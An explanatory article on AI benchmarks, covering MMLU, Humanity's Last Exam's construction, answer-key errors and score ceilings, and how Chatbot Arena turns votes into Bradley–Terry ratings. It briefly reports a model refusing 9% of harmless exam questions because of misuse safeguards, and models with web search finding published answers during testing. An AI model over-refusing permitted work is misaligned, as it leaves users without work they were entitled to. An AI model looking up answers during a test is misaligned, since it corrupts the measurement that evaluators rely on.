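# Static benchmarks for AI systems: what Chatbot Arena, CORE-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam measure, and what their scores cannot show

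## What is a static benchmark, and in what sense are these three static?

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of the systems they compare today are large language models, neural networks trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. These models power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A benchmark is usually called static if its makers settled the tasks and the correct answers before anyone tested a system on them. Humanity's Last Exam, CORE-Bench and Chatbot Arena are among the best-known benchmarks for language models. Only Humanity's Last Exam is static in every sense of the word, and people disagree about how to classify Chatbot Arena.

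### How a benchmark produces a score

Each question or task in a benchmark is an item, and the answers that count as correct make up the answer key. An older exam, MMLU, is a simple example. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced it with 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which students had gathered from practice exams and other free sources online. In one mathematics item, the model must work out how many numbers are in the list from 25 to 100. The options are 75, 76, 22 and 23, and the correct answer is B, 76.

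To test GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, the researchers gave it up to five solved examples from the same subject, followed by the new question and the word "Answer:". They took the letter to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer. The score was the percentage of letters that matched the key, so blind guessing would earn about 25%. Lambert explains in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* that since about 2024, testers have mostly let the model write out a reply, from which a program extracts the final answer. A reply in the wrong format can be marked wrong, and Lambert cites cases where this alone cut a score from 60% to almost nothing.

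Many newer benchmarks test agents. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools, such as a command line for running programs. The scaffold (Lambert and many others say "harness") is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. Scaffolds affect scores a great deal. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, language models alone solved fewer than 5% of the items in 2024, while agents solved over 30%. Time limits also affect scores. Lambert notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 6 to 15 points higher on a command-line benchmark when testers gave it three to five times longer. A score therefore measures the model, the scaffold and the test conditions together, even where a leaderboard lists only the model's name.

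### Validity, contamination and saturation

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, divide a benchmark into the phenomenon of interest, the task that stands in for it and the metric that scores the task. For GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. A mismatch between any of these parts can undermine validity. For example, AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score would therefore be a poor guide to its work with larger numbers, although both seem to be mathematics. Of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed,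 only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. If the item about the list from 25 to 100 was in the training text along with its answer, the model could produce "B" without counting anything, and might still produce "B" after someone extended the list to 101. Testers rewrite items with new numbers to catch this. MMLU is an obvious candidate for contamination because its questions came from the open internet. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists inflated scores from contamination among the three main problems of the 283 benchmarks it covers.

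A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure this loss of separation with an index. They divide the gap between the best score, *s*₁, and the fifth-best, *s*₅, by its standard error to get *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE, then compute exp(−*R*²), which approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its standard error. They calculate the standard error with the square root of the number of items in place of the number itself, which keeps very large benchmarks from looking too precise. If the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90% on a benchmark with 2,500 items, the standard error of the gap is about 5.7 points, *R* is 0.35, and the index is 0.88, which counts as high saturation. With scores of 60% and 30%, the index would be practically zero.

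By this measure, nearly half of the 60 benchmarks in the study were saturated. But the index does not show how high the scores are, so five models that all scored 5% would also get a value near 1. Akhtar and colleagues use the term "stagnation" when the top models score about the same but are still far from the ceiling, and they admit that stagnation is often hard to distinguish from saturation in practice.

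### Why MMLU stopped being enough

MMLU was hard for language models when it appeared. The three smaller versions of GPT-3 did no better than chance, and the largest scored 43.9%. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, partly from educated guesses. They expected the test to be "an enduring and informative goalpost".

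Leading models now score above 90% on MMLU. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors, gives this as the reason for building a harder exam. The last few points on an old exam carry little information. Lambert observes that most benchmarks level off between 90% and 95% because some answers in the key are wrong. A model that scores higher may only be matching those errors. Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a benchmark was valid, saturation means the task can count as solved. But researchers then can't use the benchmark to measure the next model. The same thing later happened to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, which Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes as clearly saturated.

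Humanity's Last Exam keeps the exam format but uses harder questions. It has 2,500 public questions, which nearly 1,000 experts helped to write, and its organisers keep a private test set to check for overfitting to the public one. Every question has a known answer, and a language model marks each reply against it.

CORE-Bench tests agents on scientific work rather than exam questions. Siegel and colleagues made its 270 tasks from 90 published papers. In the harder tasks, an agent has to get a paper's code running and then answer questions about the output. The agent passes a task only if all its answers are right.

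*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) notes that Chatbot Arena is now called Arena. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor to the website types any prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models, A and B, and votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The votes feed a public leaderboard.

### Four things that "static" can mean

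In the plainest sense, a benchmark is static if its items are fixed. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) uses the word this way, for tests with a fixed input and a single reference answer. The advantage of fixed items is that every model gets the same test and anyone can repeat it. Most recent benchmarks use them. For *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, Wang (2026) had a language model classify 14,767 papers that introduce or update benchmarks, and about 95% of those from January to August 2026 used a fixed collection of tasks or starting points.

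"Static" can also mean that a benchmark is built from past events, papers, code or problems whose outcomes someone already knew. Such benchmarks usually have fixed items, but not always. A benchmark that takes new problems from weekly programming contests keeps changing its items, yet each problem has a known solution by the time a model attempts it. ForecastBench, which *LivingArena* (2026) cites as an example of dynamic evaluation, contains questions about future events, so nobody knows the answers when the model replies.

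A third complaint is that the system cannot interact with the task. In *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026) count an evaluation as interactive only if what the system encounters next depends at least partly on what it did before, and that dependence matters for the evaluation. A short task with one tool call may therefore qualify, while a long conversation whose later prompts were scripted in advance does not.

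A benchmark can be interactive and still use fixed items. Asuka-Bench, one of Wang's examples, has 50 fixed web-development tasks, but the agent can revise its work after feedback from tests in a browser. Among the 2026 papers in Wang's collection, about 28% included interaction, and nearly nine in ten of those also used fixed tasks. These figures are approximate because a model labelled the papers and Wang did not check the labels' accuracy in detail, but the overlap is too large to be the result of labelling errors.

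Removing interaction can change what a test measures. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) presents the same 120 tasks in interactive and static forms. In one interactive task, the model acts as an assistant and has to find and bring two bottles of coconut milk. In the static version, it looks at a fixed sequence of images and says where the bottles are. All eight models tested scored higher on the static versions. Part of the gap must come from the easier request, since pointing at a bottle is less work than fetching it. But the models also completed some tasks only in the interactive form, which would be odd if the static version were simply an easier test of the same ability.

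Finally, a benchmark can be static because the system cannot learn during the test. Adaptation means learning the rules of an unfamiliar task while taking the test and acting on them. An ordinary exam doesn't allow this, because no question depends on what the model discovered in an earlier one. Interaction makes adaptation possible but doesn't guarantee it, since an agent may get plenty of feedback on a task whose rules it already knew. Xuan and colleagues find that tests with memory and dependencies across sessions are still comparatively rare, and critics of fixed tests base most of their argument on this point.

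| Sense of "static" | Humanity's Last Exam | CORE-Bench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed items | Yes: 2,500 public questions | Yes: 270 tasks | No: users write new prompts every day |
| Material from the past | Yes: each answer was known beforehand | Yes: code and data from published papers | Prompts are new, but the ranking pools past votes |
| No interaction with the task | Yes: one question, one reply | No: the agent runs commands and sees the results | Mostly: users can follow up, but few do |
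| No learning during the test | Yes: every question stands alone | Mostly: the agent can correct itself within a task, but each task starts afresh | Mostly: a model can use what a user tells it, but only within one conversation |

CORE-Bench is the mixed case. If an installation fails, the agent sees the error message and can try another version of the missing library, which counts as interaction by Xuan and colleagues' standard. But the score depends only on the answers in the agent's final report, so an agent that spent an hour making mistakes gets the same score as one that reached the same answers directly.

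### Why people disagree about Chatbot Arena

Many researchers present Chatbot Arena as the solution to the problems of static tests. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) sorts benchmarks by the source of their questions (a stored dataset or a live stream) and by their standard of success (known answers or human preference). MMLU uses stored questions with known answers, while the Arena takes live questions and judges the responses by human preference. The paper argues that stored questions leak into training data over time and that many complex requests have no definitive answer. An earlier paper by much the same team, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), gave the more practical reason that MMLU could not effectively distinguish a raw language model from a version tuned for conversation, even though users strongly preferred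 the tuned one. *Inclusion Arena* (2025) credits Chatbot Arena with pioneering the move towards live evaluation by people, and *LivingArena* lists it among "interactive arenas".

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, believe that human-level general intelligence in machines is mathematically impossible. They dismiss the Arena along with the fixed tests that others cite as evidence against this view. They grant that the Arena's founders meant it to solve the problem of static benchmarks, but they think its leaderboard measures how persuasive a reply is to typical users with typical questions, and is little evidence of performance on long tasks with real consequences.

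The Arena's own figures give them some support. In the data that Chiang and colleagues had collected by January 2024, the average conversation had 1.3 turns. Since every conversation has at least one turn, at least about 70% must have ended after one prompt and one pair of replies. A user who writes back does create a little interaction, because the new prompt depends on what the models wrote. In most votes, however, users judged single replies to single requests, as an exam does. The ranking is also built from past votes on past prompts. According to a talk that AI Engineer (2026) summarised, there were more than 5.5 million such votes on text by 2026, going back to 2023.

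Critics can fairly call Chatbot Arena static in the sense that its exchanges are short and the model learns almost nothing during them, but its items are not fixed, because nobody can publish future prompts in advance.

Chatbot Arena has no answer key, so its scoring does not check whether the winning reply is true, and a user who asks about something unfamiliar may have no way to tell. The missing key does not make the Arena static. It also means there is no fixed maximum score, so people can keep preferring one reply to another long after the questions in an exam like MMLU have stopped separating the models. The preferred reply may still be poor, since a user who asks for a joke and gets two bad ones can vote for the less bad one instead of pressing "both are bad".

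## How was Humanity's Last Exam built, and what do its scores mean?

Unlike Chatbot Arena, Humanity's Last Exam has an answer key for every question. Its scores depend on how accurate that key is and on which questions the organisers kept. They accepted only questions that the leading models of 2024 mostly got wrong, which made the exam hard but also made it easier for questions with errors in the answer key to get in.

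### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data and testing to AI developers, ran the Humanity's Last Exam project together. They describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, which *Nature* published in January 2026. Contributors came from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries, and most were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question was accepted could also become a co-author of the paper.

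Each submission consisted of a question, its answer, a detailed solution, and the contributor's name and institution. The answer had to be short and definite so that a program could check it, and it was not supposed to turn up in a quick web search. The organisers ruled out open-ended questions, matters of opinion and anything to do with weapons of mass destruction. One published example is about a small, paired oval bone set into the flat tendon of a hummingbird's tail muscle. The model must give the number of paired tendons the bone supports. Another example requires translating a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone.

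Before any reviewer saw a question, the organisers tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. They also tested text-only questions on two more OpenAI models, o1-mini and o1-preview. A question that needed a written answer advanced to review only if every model failed it. A multiple-choice question could advance even if one model answered correctly, since that model might have guessed. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions advanced to review.

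Reviewers with graduate degrees then reviewed questions in their own fields. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, mainly to help its author make it more precise, and about 6,000 questions remained. In the second round, organisers and expert reviewers chose the final set, which they divided into the 2,500 public questions and a private test set. The reviewers mostly judged whether a question followed the guidelines. The organisers did not expect them to fully check the accuracy of every solution, because many of the subjects were so specialised.

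After the first release, the organisers offered rewards for error reports and checked each report by hand, consulting the question's author where necessary. They also looked for questions that a model could answer only with web search, and removed those whose answers were easy to find. Thousands of late submissions went through manual review and supplied a second private set.

Mathematics makes up 41% of the public questions, biology and medicine 11%, computer science and AI 10%, physics 9%, chemistry 7% and engineering 4%. The humanities and social sciences together make up 9%, and a mix of other subjects makes up the remaining 9%. About 14% of the questions include an image that the model has to understand. About 24% of all the questions are multiple choice, with at least five options, and the rest need an exact answer.

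This mix matters when someone reads the overall score as a measure of general academic knowledge. A model that answered 80% of the mathematics questions and 30% of the others correctly would score about 50%. A model that answered half the questions correctly in every subject would get the same score, although a historian would find it much more useful.

### How a reply becomes a score

The tester asks the model for an explanation, a final answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. A second model, OpenAI's o3-mini in the organisers' own runs, then compares the final answer with the answer key. It can accept an equivalent form, such as a decimal in place of a fraction, and small differences in numerical answers. It is instructed not to solve the problem or argue for a different answer. This keeps the marking consistent, but if the key is wrong, the marker will reject a correct answer.

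The tester can also use the confidence figures to measure calibration. A model is well calibrated if it is right about half the time when it states 50% confidence, and about 90% of the time when it states 90%. The tester sorts the replies into groups with similar stated confidence, then finds the gap in each group *b* between the average confidence *c*ᵦ and the share of correct answers *a*ᵦ. The root mean square calibration error is √(Σ (*n*ᵦ/*N*)(*a*ᵦ − *c*ᵦ)²), where *n*ᵦ is the number of replies in the group and *N* is the total number of replies. A perfectly calibrated model would have an error of zero, even if it answered few questions correctly.

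GPT-4o answered only 2.7% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 89 points, so its stated confidence must typically have been around 90%. GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, had an error of 50 points. That is a real improvement, but its stated confidence is still almost useless for deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

The organisers also compared accuracy with the length of the models' replies, including the reasoning that models write before answering. Accuracy rose with length up to about 16,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and then fell. They take this as a sign that a larger reasoning budget is not always best. But models may write the most on questions they can't solve, in which case the fall would be weak evidence that stopping earlier would have helped.

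### What filtering against models does

GPT-4o's score of 2.7% is the share of questions it answered correctly after the organisers had removed those it had already answered correctly, along with many that other models had solved. The score therefore doesn't show what share of expert questions GPT-4o could answer in 2024. Fewer than one in five attempts to submit a question passed this filter. The organisers acknowledge in their paper that the low scores were partly by design. They attribute the remaining correct answers to chance, since a model can fail a question on one try and get it right on the next.

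Filtering also makes it harder to compare older and newer models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which helped to filter the questions, scored 4.1%, while its successor Claude 4 Sonnet, which did not, scored 7.8%. Some of that difference probably reflects greater ability, but a new model of the same ability could also score higher, because nobody had removed the questions it happened to get right. The organisers warn against reading much into small changes in scores near zero.

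Filtering out questions that models answer correctly can also raise the share of questions with a wrong answer in the key. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, and 50 of them, or 5%, have a wrong answer in the key. The models solve 60% of the 950 sound questions, so the filter rejects 570 and keeps 380. On the other 50, a model that answers correctly disagrees with the key and is marked wrong. Unless a model makes the same mistake as the question's author, all 50 pass the filter. That leaves 430 questions, about 12% of which have a wrong answer in the key.

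In general, if a share *e* of submissions has a wrong key and the models solve a share *s* of the sound ones, the share of surviving questions with a wrong key is *e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *s*)). This share rises as models improve. If they solved 90% of the sound questions, only 95 of those would survive alongside the 50 faulty ones, and about a third of the remaining questions would have a wrong key. This can happen without carelessness or dishonesty, since the original error rate was only 5% in both cases.

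The exam's totals show how strong the effect could have been. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong answer key and all of those passed the filter, they would have made up 3,500 of the 13,000 survivors, or 27%. The true figure could be quite different, because some attempts were reworked questions. Contributors could revise a question and try again, and the organisers encouraged this when a model had reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Reviewers then removed most of the 13,000, presumably including some with wrong answers. But they were not required to check every solution, so their review could not be relied on to correct the filter's effect.

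### Scores from 2.7% to the mid-fifties

Of the four main models in the filter, o1 did best in the organisers' later tests, with 8.0%. Within a year of the exam's release, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 21.6% and GPT-5 reached 25.3%. The organisers list these later models separately because their developers could have seen the public questions. Memorisation would be a separate problem from any errors in the exam's answers.

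By early 2026 the best scores were around 40%. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured 40.4% for Gemini 3 Pro and 39.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 on the questions without images, averaging five replies to each question. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, also leaves out questions with images, which reduces the exam to 2,158 questions. In August 2026 its *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* listed Claude Fable 5 first with 55.5%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 54.9%.

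| Model | Questions | Tools | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Full set | No | 2.7% |
| o1 | Full set | No | 8.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Full set | No | 21.6% |
| GPT-5 | Full set | No | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Text only | No | 39.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Text only | No | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Text only | No | 54.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Text only | No | 55.5% |

The top two models are 0.6 points apart, or about 13 questions. With 2,158 questions, each score has a margin of error of about two points either way, so the scores don't show which model is better. Consistent with this, Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5.

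Safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity also complicate Fable 5's score, because they sometimes block harmless questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model refused 9% of the exam's questions and still scored 53%, the highest result at the time. Artificial Analysis reports a score of 55.5% "with Opus 4.8 fallback", meaning that an older model answered when Fable 5 refused. That score is not quite a single model's, though it is a fair measure of what a customer would get from the service.

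Scores with and without tools need to be tracked separately. A model without tools has to answer from what it learned in training and what it can work out, but if it can search the web and run programs, the exam becomes partly a test of research skills. A web summary of Anthropic's tests, also titled *Humanity’s Last Exam*, reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. With tools, the model could use up to three million tokens on a question, clearing space by summarising its earlier work every 50,000 tokens.

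A model with web search can cheat, because the public questions and discussions of their answers are online. Anthropic blocked the sites it knew had this material. It then had Claude Opus 4.6 read every transcript for signs that the model being tested had found an answer anyway, and counted confirmed cases as wrong. Another laboratory that blocked fewer sites could get a higher score from the same model.

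People often mix these series up. The video-call company Zoom set up its *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* partly because others put full and text-only results side by side, and because the official leaderboard covers only models without tools. An aggregator site lists 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. If the model ran without tools, its score is almost 19 points above Fable 5's. If it had tools, the score should be compared with Mythos Preview's 64.7%, and the gain is 9.5 points.

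On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the original exam with HLE-Diamond in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks. Artificial Analysis (2026) describes HLE-Diamond as a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Its guide to methods, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, now lists the original among its "legacy" evaluations. Fable 5.2 leads the new index with 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, but HLE-Diamond is only one of the index's nine tests, so the 65 can't be compared with Fable 5's exam score of 55.5%.

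### How many of the answers are wrong?

In July 2025, FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI systems for science, published an audit by Skarlinski, Laurent, Bou and White titled *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*. Chemistry, biology and medicine together make up about 18% of the exam. Even if 30% of the answers in all three subjects were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would lose only about five percentage points overall, provided the other subjects had no wrong answers.

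In their paper, the organisers respond with a review of the biology, chemistry and health questions that FutureHouse had singled out. Experts disagreed with the answer key on about 18% of them. Counting a question as faulty whenever a single reviewer disagreed would have raised the figure to 25%, close to what FutureHouse found with a similar method. The organisers argue that one reviewer is not enough, because in several cases a reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that settled the matter and that the others had missed.

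This is a good reason to prefer 18% to 25%. The organisers' other defence is weaker. They say some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, so an outsider may not find the answer in published work. An audit might therefore wrongly flag a sound question, but hardly anyone could tell if the contributor was mistaken. They add that some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the options given, while outside reviewers looked for evidence to support an answer of their own. That is a fair complaint about those reviews, but it cannot apply to the three quarters of the exam that isn't multiple-choice.

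The organisers also audited the whole exam by recruiting students from leading American universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full. They discussed each apparent error with the students and the question's author until they agreed. The first sample revealed some common faults, such as answers that depended on how a number was rounded. The organisers removed or revised similar questions throughout the exam, then repeated the audit with 200 new ones. They estimate that experts would disagree with 15.4% of the public answer key, though with a sample of 200 the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 20%. The organisers say their estimated rate is in line with other well-known benchmarks.

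*HLE-Verified* (February 2026) covers all 2,500 questions. Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba had outside experts judge the question, the answer and the written solution separately. Several models also made eight attempts at each question, mainly to find questions where they consistently disagreed with the answer key. The team's own experts then decided what to keep, and approved 668 questions unchanged. Two independent groups of experts proposed repairs for the faulty ones, and the team certified 1,143 revised questions. It left the other 689 as uncertain.

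These numbers look much worse than 15.4%, but more than 668 questions may have had the right answer. Many of the 1,143 revisions were to the written solution, which isn't used in marking. The team also attempted repairs only in fields where it thought experts could settle the answer. The uncertain group therefore includes many questions from engineering and the humanities, and a question about Biblical Hebrew, for example, could be in it without having any errors.

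Still, some errors were clear. In one medical question, a patient had complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements. The answer key placed the damage in the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem, but the correct answer was the midbrain. Of the answer faults in the revised biology and medicine questions, 97% were incorrect answers rather than incomplete or ambiguous ones.

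Repairing the exam raised every model's score. On the text-only questions, Gemini 3 Pro went from 40.4% to 48.2% and GPT-5.2 from 33.4% to 43.3%. Calibration also improved. GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 45 to 36 points, so some of its apparent overconfidence had come from correct answers that had been marked wrong because of errors in the answer key. The seven models in the main comparison stayed in the same order, except that the repairs broke one tie.

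The repairs may inflate models' scores. Models helped identify suspicious questions and suggested corrected answers, so the new answer key may lean towards the answers that models tend to give. Experts made the final decisions, but they saw these suggestions first.

### The highest attainable score

If 15.4% of the answer key is wrong, a model that knew every correct answer would score about 85%, and it could score higher only by matching the key's errors.

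The Alibaba results allow a rough check on the original exam's ceiling. After the team changed the wording or answers of some questions, the seven models got between 43% and 52% of those questions right, and their scores on the whole text-only exam rose by 8 to 12 points. A model that could answer all of the repaired questions would have gained about twice as much, or roughly 16 to 24 points, which puts the ceiling somewhere between 76% and 84%. Errors among the 689 uncertain questions would lower it further. If the models' suggestions biased the repairs, the true ceiling would be higher.

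With a ceiling near 80%, Fable 5's 55.5% would be about 70% of what was attainable, and the aggregator's 74.2% for Fable 5.2 would leave very little room for improvement. The organisers expected models to reach the limit set by errors in the original exam. They announced HLE-Rolling, a version that they will keep updating with corrections and new questions, so that researchers can switch to it when that happens.

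### Do human experts score 90%?

News articles often compare these results with a human score of about 90%. In *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance*, Voss (2026) wrote in November that human experts still beat the best AI by more than 40 points on the exam. Voss named Claude Opus 4.7 as the leading model without tools, at 46.9%, but this was already out of date because Artificial Analysis had Fable 5 at 55.5% by August.

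The 90% figure for humans appears not to be based on any measurement. The organisers report scores only for models, although they describe "a marked gap" between models and human experts. The closest they came to testing people was the audit in which students solved samples of 200 questions. For that audit, they report how often experts disagreed with the answer key after discussion, not how many questions a person got right on a first attempt. The 90% may have come from Hendrycks and colleagues' rough estimate for experts on MMLU, which has much easier questions.

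A score of 90% would also be surprising given the audits. If experts disagree with 15.4% of the answer key, specialists who answered every question correctly would score about 85%. Real specialists could reach 90% only if the true error rate was at the low end of the organisers' margin and they made practically no mistakes.

Humanity's Last Exam has no single human score, because the result depends on who takes it. An expert on hummingbird anatomy probably can't read Palmyrene, so one person taking the whole exam would do badly. Giving each question to a specialist would produce a much higher score, but how high would depend on how narrow the specialisms were. If the contributors answered their own questions, they would score 100% by definition. An article that quotes a human score should therefore say which people it refers to.

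The filter would bias even a careful comparison between models and experts. The organisers removed questions that models could answer, but not questions that people could answer. If they had also given each question to six experts and rejected it when any of them answered correctly, the human score would have started near zero too. So when the exam was new, the gap between models and experts on these questions exaggerated the gap on expert questions in general. The bias should shrink as models become less like the ones used for filtering, but nobody has measured how much of it is left.

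### What a high score would show

The organisers say that high accuracy on the exam would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions with verifiable answers, along with up-to-date scientific knowledge. Despite the exam's name, they say high accuracy would not, on its own, show that a model could do research independently or had general intelligence. Scale AI repeats this on the exam's leaderboard page.

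This is because every question in the exam comes from someone who already knew the answer, or thought they did, and who had made sure that the answer was short and unambiguous. A researcher has to find a question worth asking, and may spend months on it before learning that it has no clear answer. A model could be very good at answering exam questions but poor at finding and investigating new ones.

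Evidence of research ability has to come from actual research. For example, Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that during testing the models solved two open problems in black hole physics and produced a formal version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Neither task would have qualified for the exam, because the answers to the physics problems were unknown and a formal proof is far too long for an answer key.

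## What does Chatbot Arena measure, and how do votes become a ranking?

Chatbot Arena has no answer key, so it scores models by having visitors compare their replies. A statistical formula turns millions of votes into one rating for each model. The ratings measure which replies visitors prefer on the prompts they happen to write, so they are a good guide to quality only where visitors can recognise it.

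### How a battle works

Suppose a visitor asks for a week of cheap vegetarian dinners. The site picks two models and shows their replies side by side without naming the models, and the visitor compares them and votes. Each of these contests is called a battle. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the names immediately after the vote and then picks a new pair, even if the visitor stays in the same chat.

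Visitors can also choose two models by name and compare them, but those votes don't affect the ranking, since people might favour a company they already like. Some visitors try to get around the anonymity by asking the models who they are. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena uses a language model to flag these conversations, which make up less than 4% of votes, and discards them. Arena also limits how often the most common prompts count, which removes around 10% of votes.

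Some of the unnamed models are unreleased, and their developers are testing them under codenames. Critics object that this private testing and unequal access to the Arena's data favour a few large companies.

Since May 2026 the ranking has included votes from people who came to chat with one particular model. Arena turns 10% of these chats into battles. These prompts tend to be longer, harder and more often about code, so the change affected what the ranking measures as well as the number of votes.

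### Origin and current leaders

LMSYS, a research group with members at Berkeley and several other universities, opened Chatbot Arena in April 2023. Zheng and colleagues collected about 30,000 votes in the first month, and Chiang and colleagues had about 240,000 from 90,000 users by January 2024. LMSYS moved the project to a separate website in September 2024 (*Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The project then became a company, LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena in January 2026.

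*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October, when its annualised revenue had passed $100 million. The company sells evaluations to businesses and to AI developers, whose models it also ranks.

On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard from Arena (2026) had 427 models and 9.2 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with a rating of 1,527, ahead of two other Gemini 4 models and Meta's Muse Wonder. No OpenAI model was in the top 15, although GPT-6 Astra had joined the leaderboard in September. Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth, but it leads Artificial Analysis's index. Both rankings can be right, because the index mostly tests whether models complete difficult tasks correctly, while Arena's voters choose the reply they like better.

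### The Bradley–Terry model

Arena calculates its ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking competitors by the results of their contests. Each competitor has a rating *R*, and the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one beats the other:

*P*(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ⱼ − *R*ᵢ)/400))

If *i* has a rating of 1,500 and *j* has 1,400, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to the power of −0.25 is about 0.56, so *i* should win 1/1.56 of the battles, or 64%. A lead of 200 points corresponds to 76%, and a lead of 400 points to 91%. Elo ratings in chess use the same scale, and Arena used Elo at first. Elo ratings change after every game, so they depend on the order of the results, whereas Arena now fits its ratings to all the votes at once.

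Applying the formula to the November leaderboard shows how close the leading models are:

| Opponent | Rating | Expected wins for Gemini 4 Carbon (1,527) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 | 51% |
| Muse Wonder | 1,512 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,502 | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,436 | 63% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1,305 | 78% |

Granite 4.1 8B is a small model that costs far less to run than Gemini 4 Carbon, yet this formula predicts that visitors will prefer its reply more than one time in five. Many prompts are probably easy enough for both models to answer well, so visitors choose between the replies by taste.

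A program chooses the ratings that make the actual votes as likely as possible. Each vote adds a penalty of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the formula gives to that result, and the program minimises the total. If the favourite has a 100-point lead, its win adds 0.45 and its defeat adds 1.02. With only two models and a result of 640 wins to 360, the ratings would be about 100 points apart. With hundreds of models, no set of ratings matches every pair's results, so the fit is a compromise.

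A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 50 points to every rating would not change its results. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) reports that Arena anchored the scale by giving an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, a fixed rating of 1,114. A rating of 1,527 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other models' ratings.

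Ratings also cannot show whether users are satisfied. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* estimates that the average model in the Arena in August 2024 would have won 78% of battles against the average one from May 2023, a lead of about 220 points. Yet visitors voted "both are bad" 19.4% of the time at the start of that period and 20.6% at the end. For the same pairs of unchanged models, that share rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, which suggests that people had become harder to please. The stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024. The order stayed stable while people's standards rose, which is good evidence for basing a ranking on comparisons.

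Some pairs of models meet much more often than others, partly because Arena matches close rivals more often so that it needs fewer votes to tell them apart. University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (July 2025) describes tests in which Bradley–Terry ratings were accurate only when each model had the same number of comparisons. Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports, was more accurate when the numbers were unequal. Also in July 2025, Arena improved its correction for uneven matching, which gives a battle less weight when its two models meet often.

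### What the confidence intervals cover

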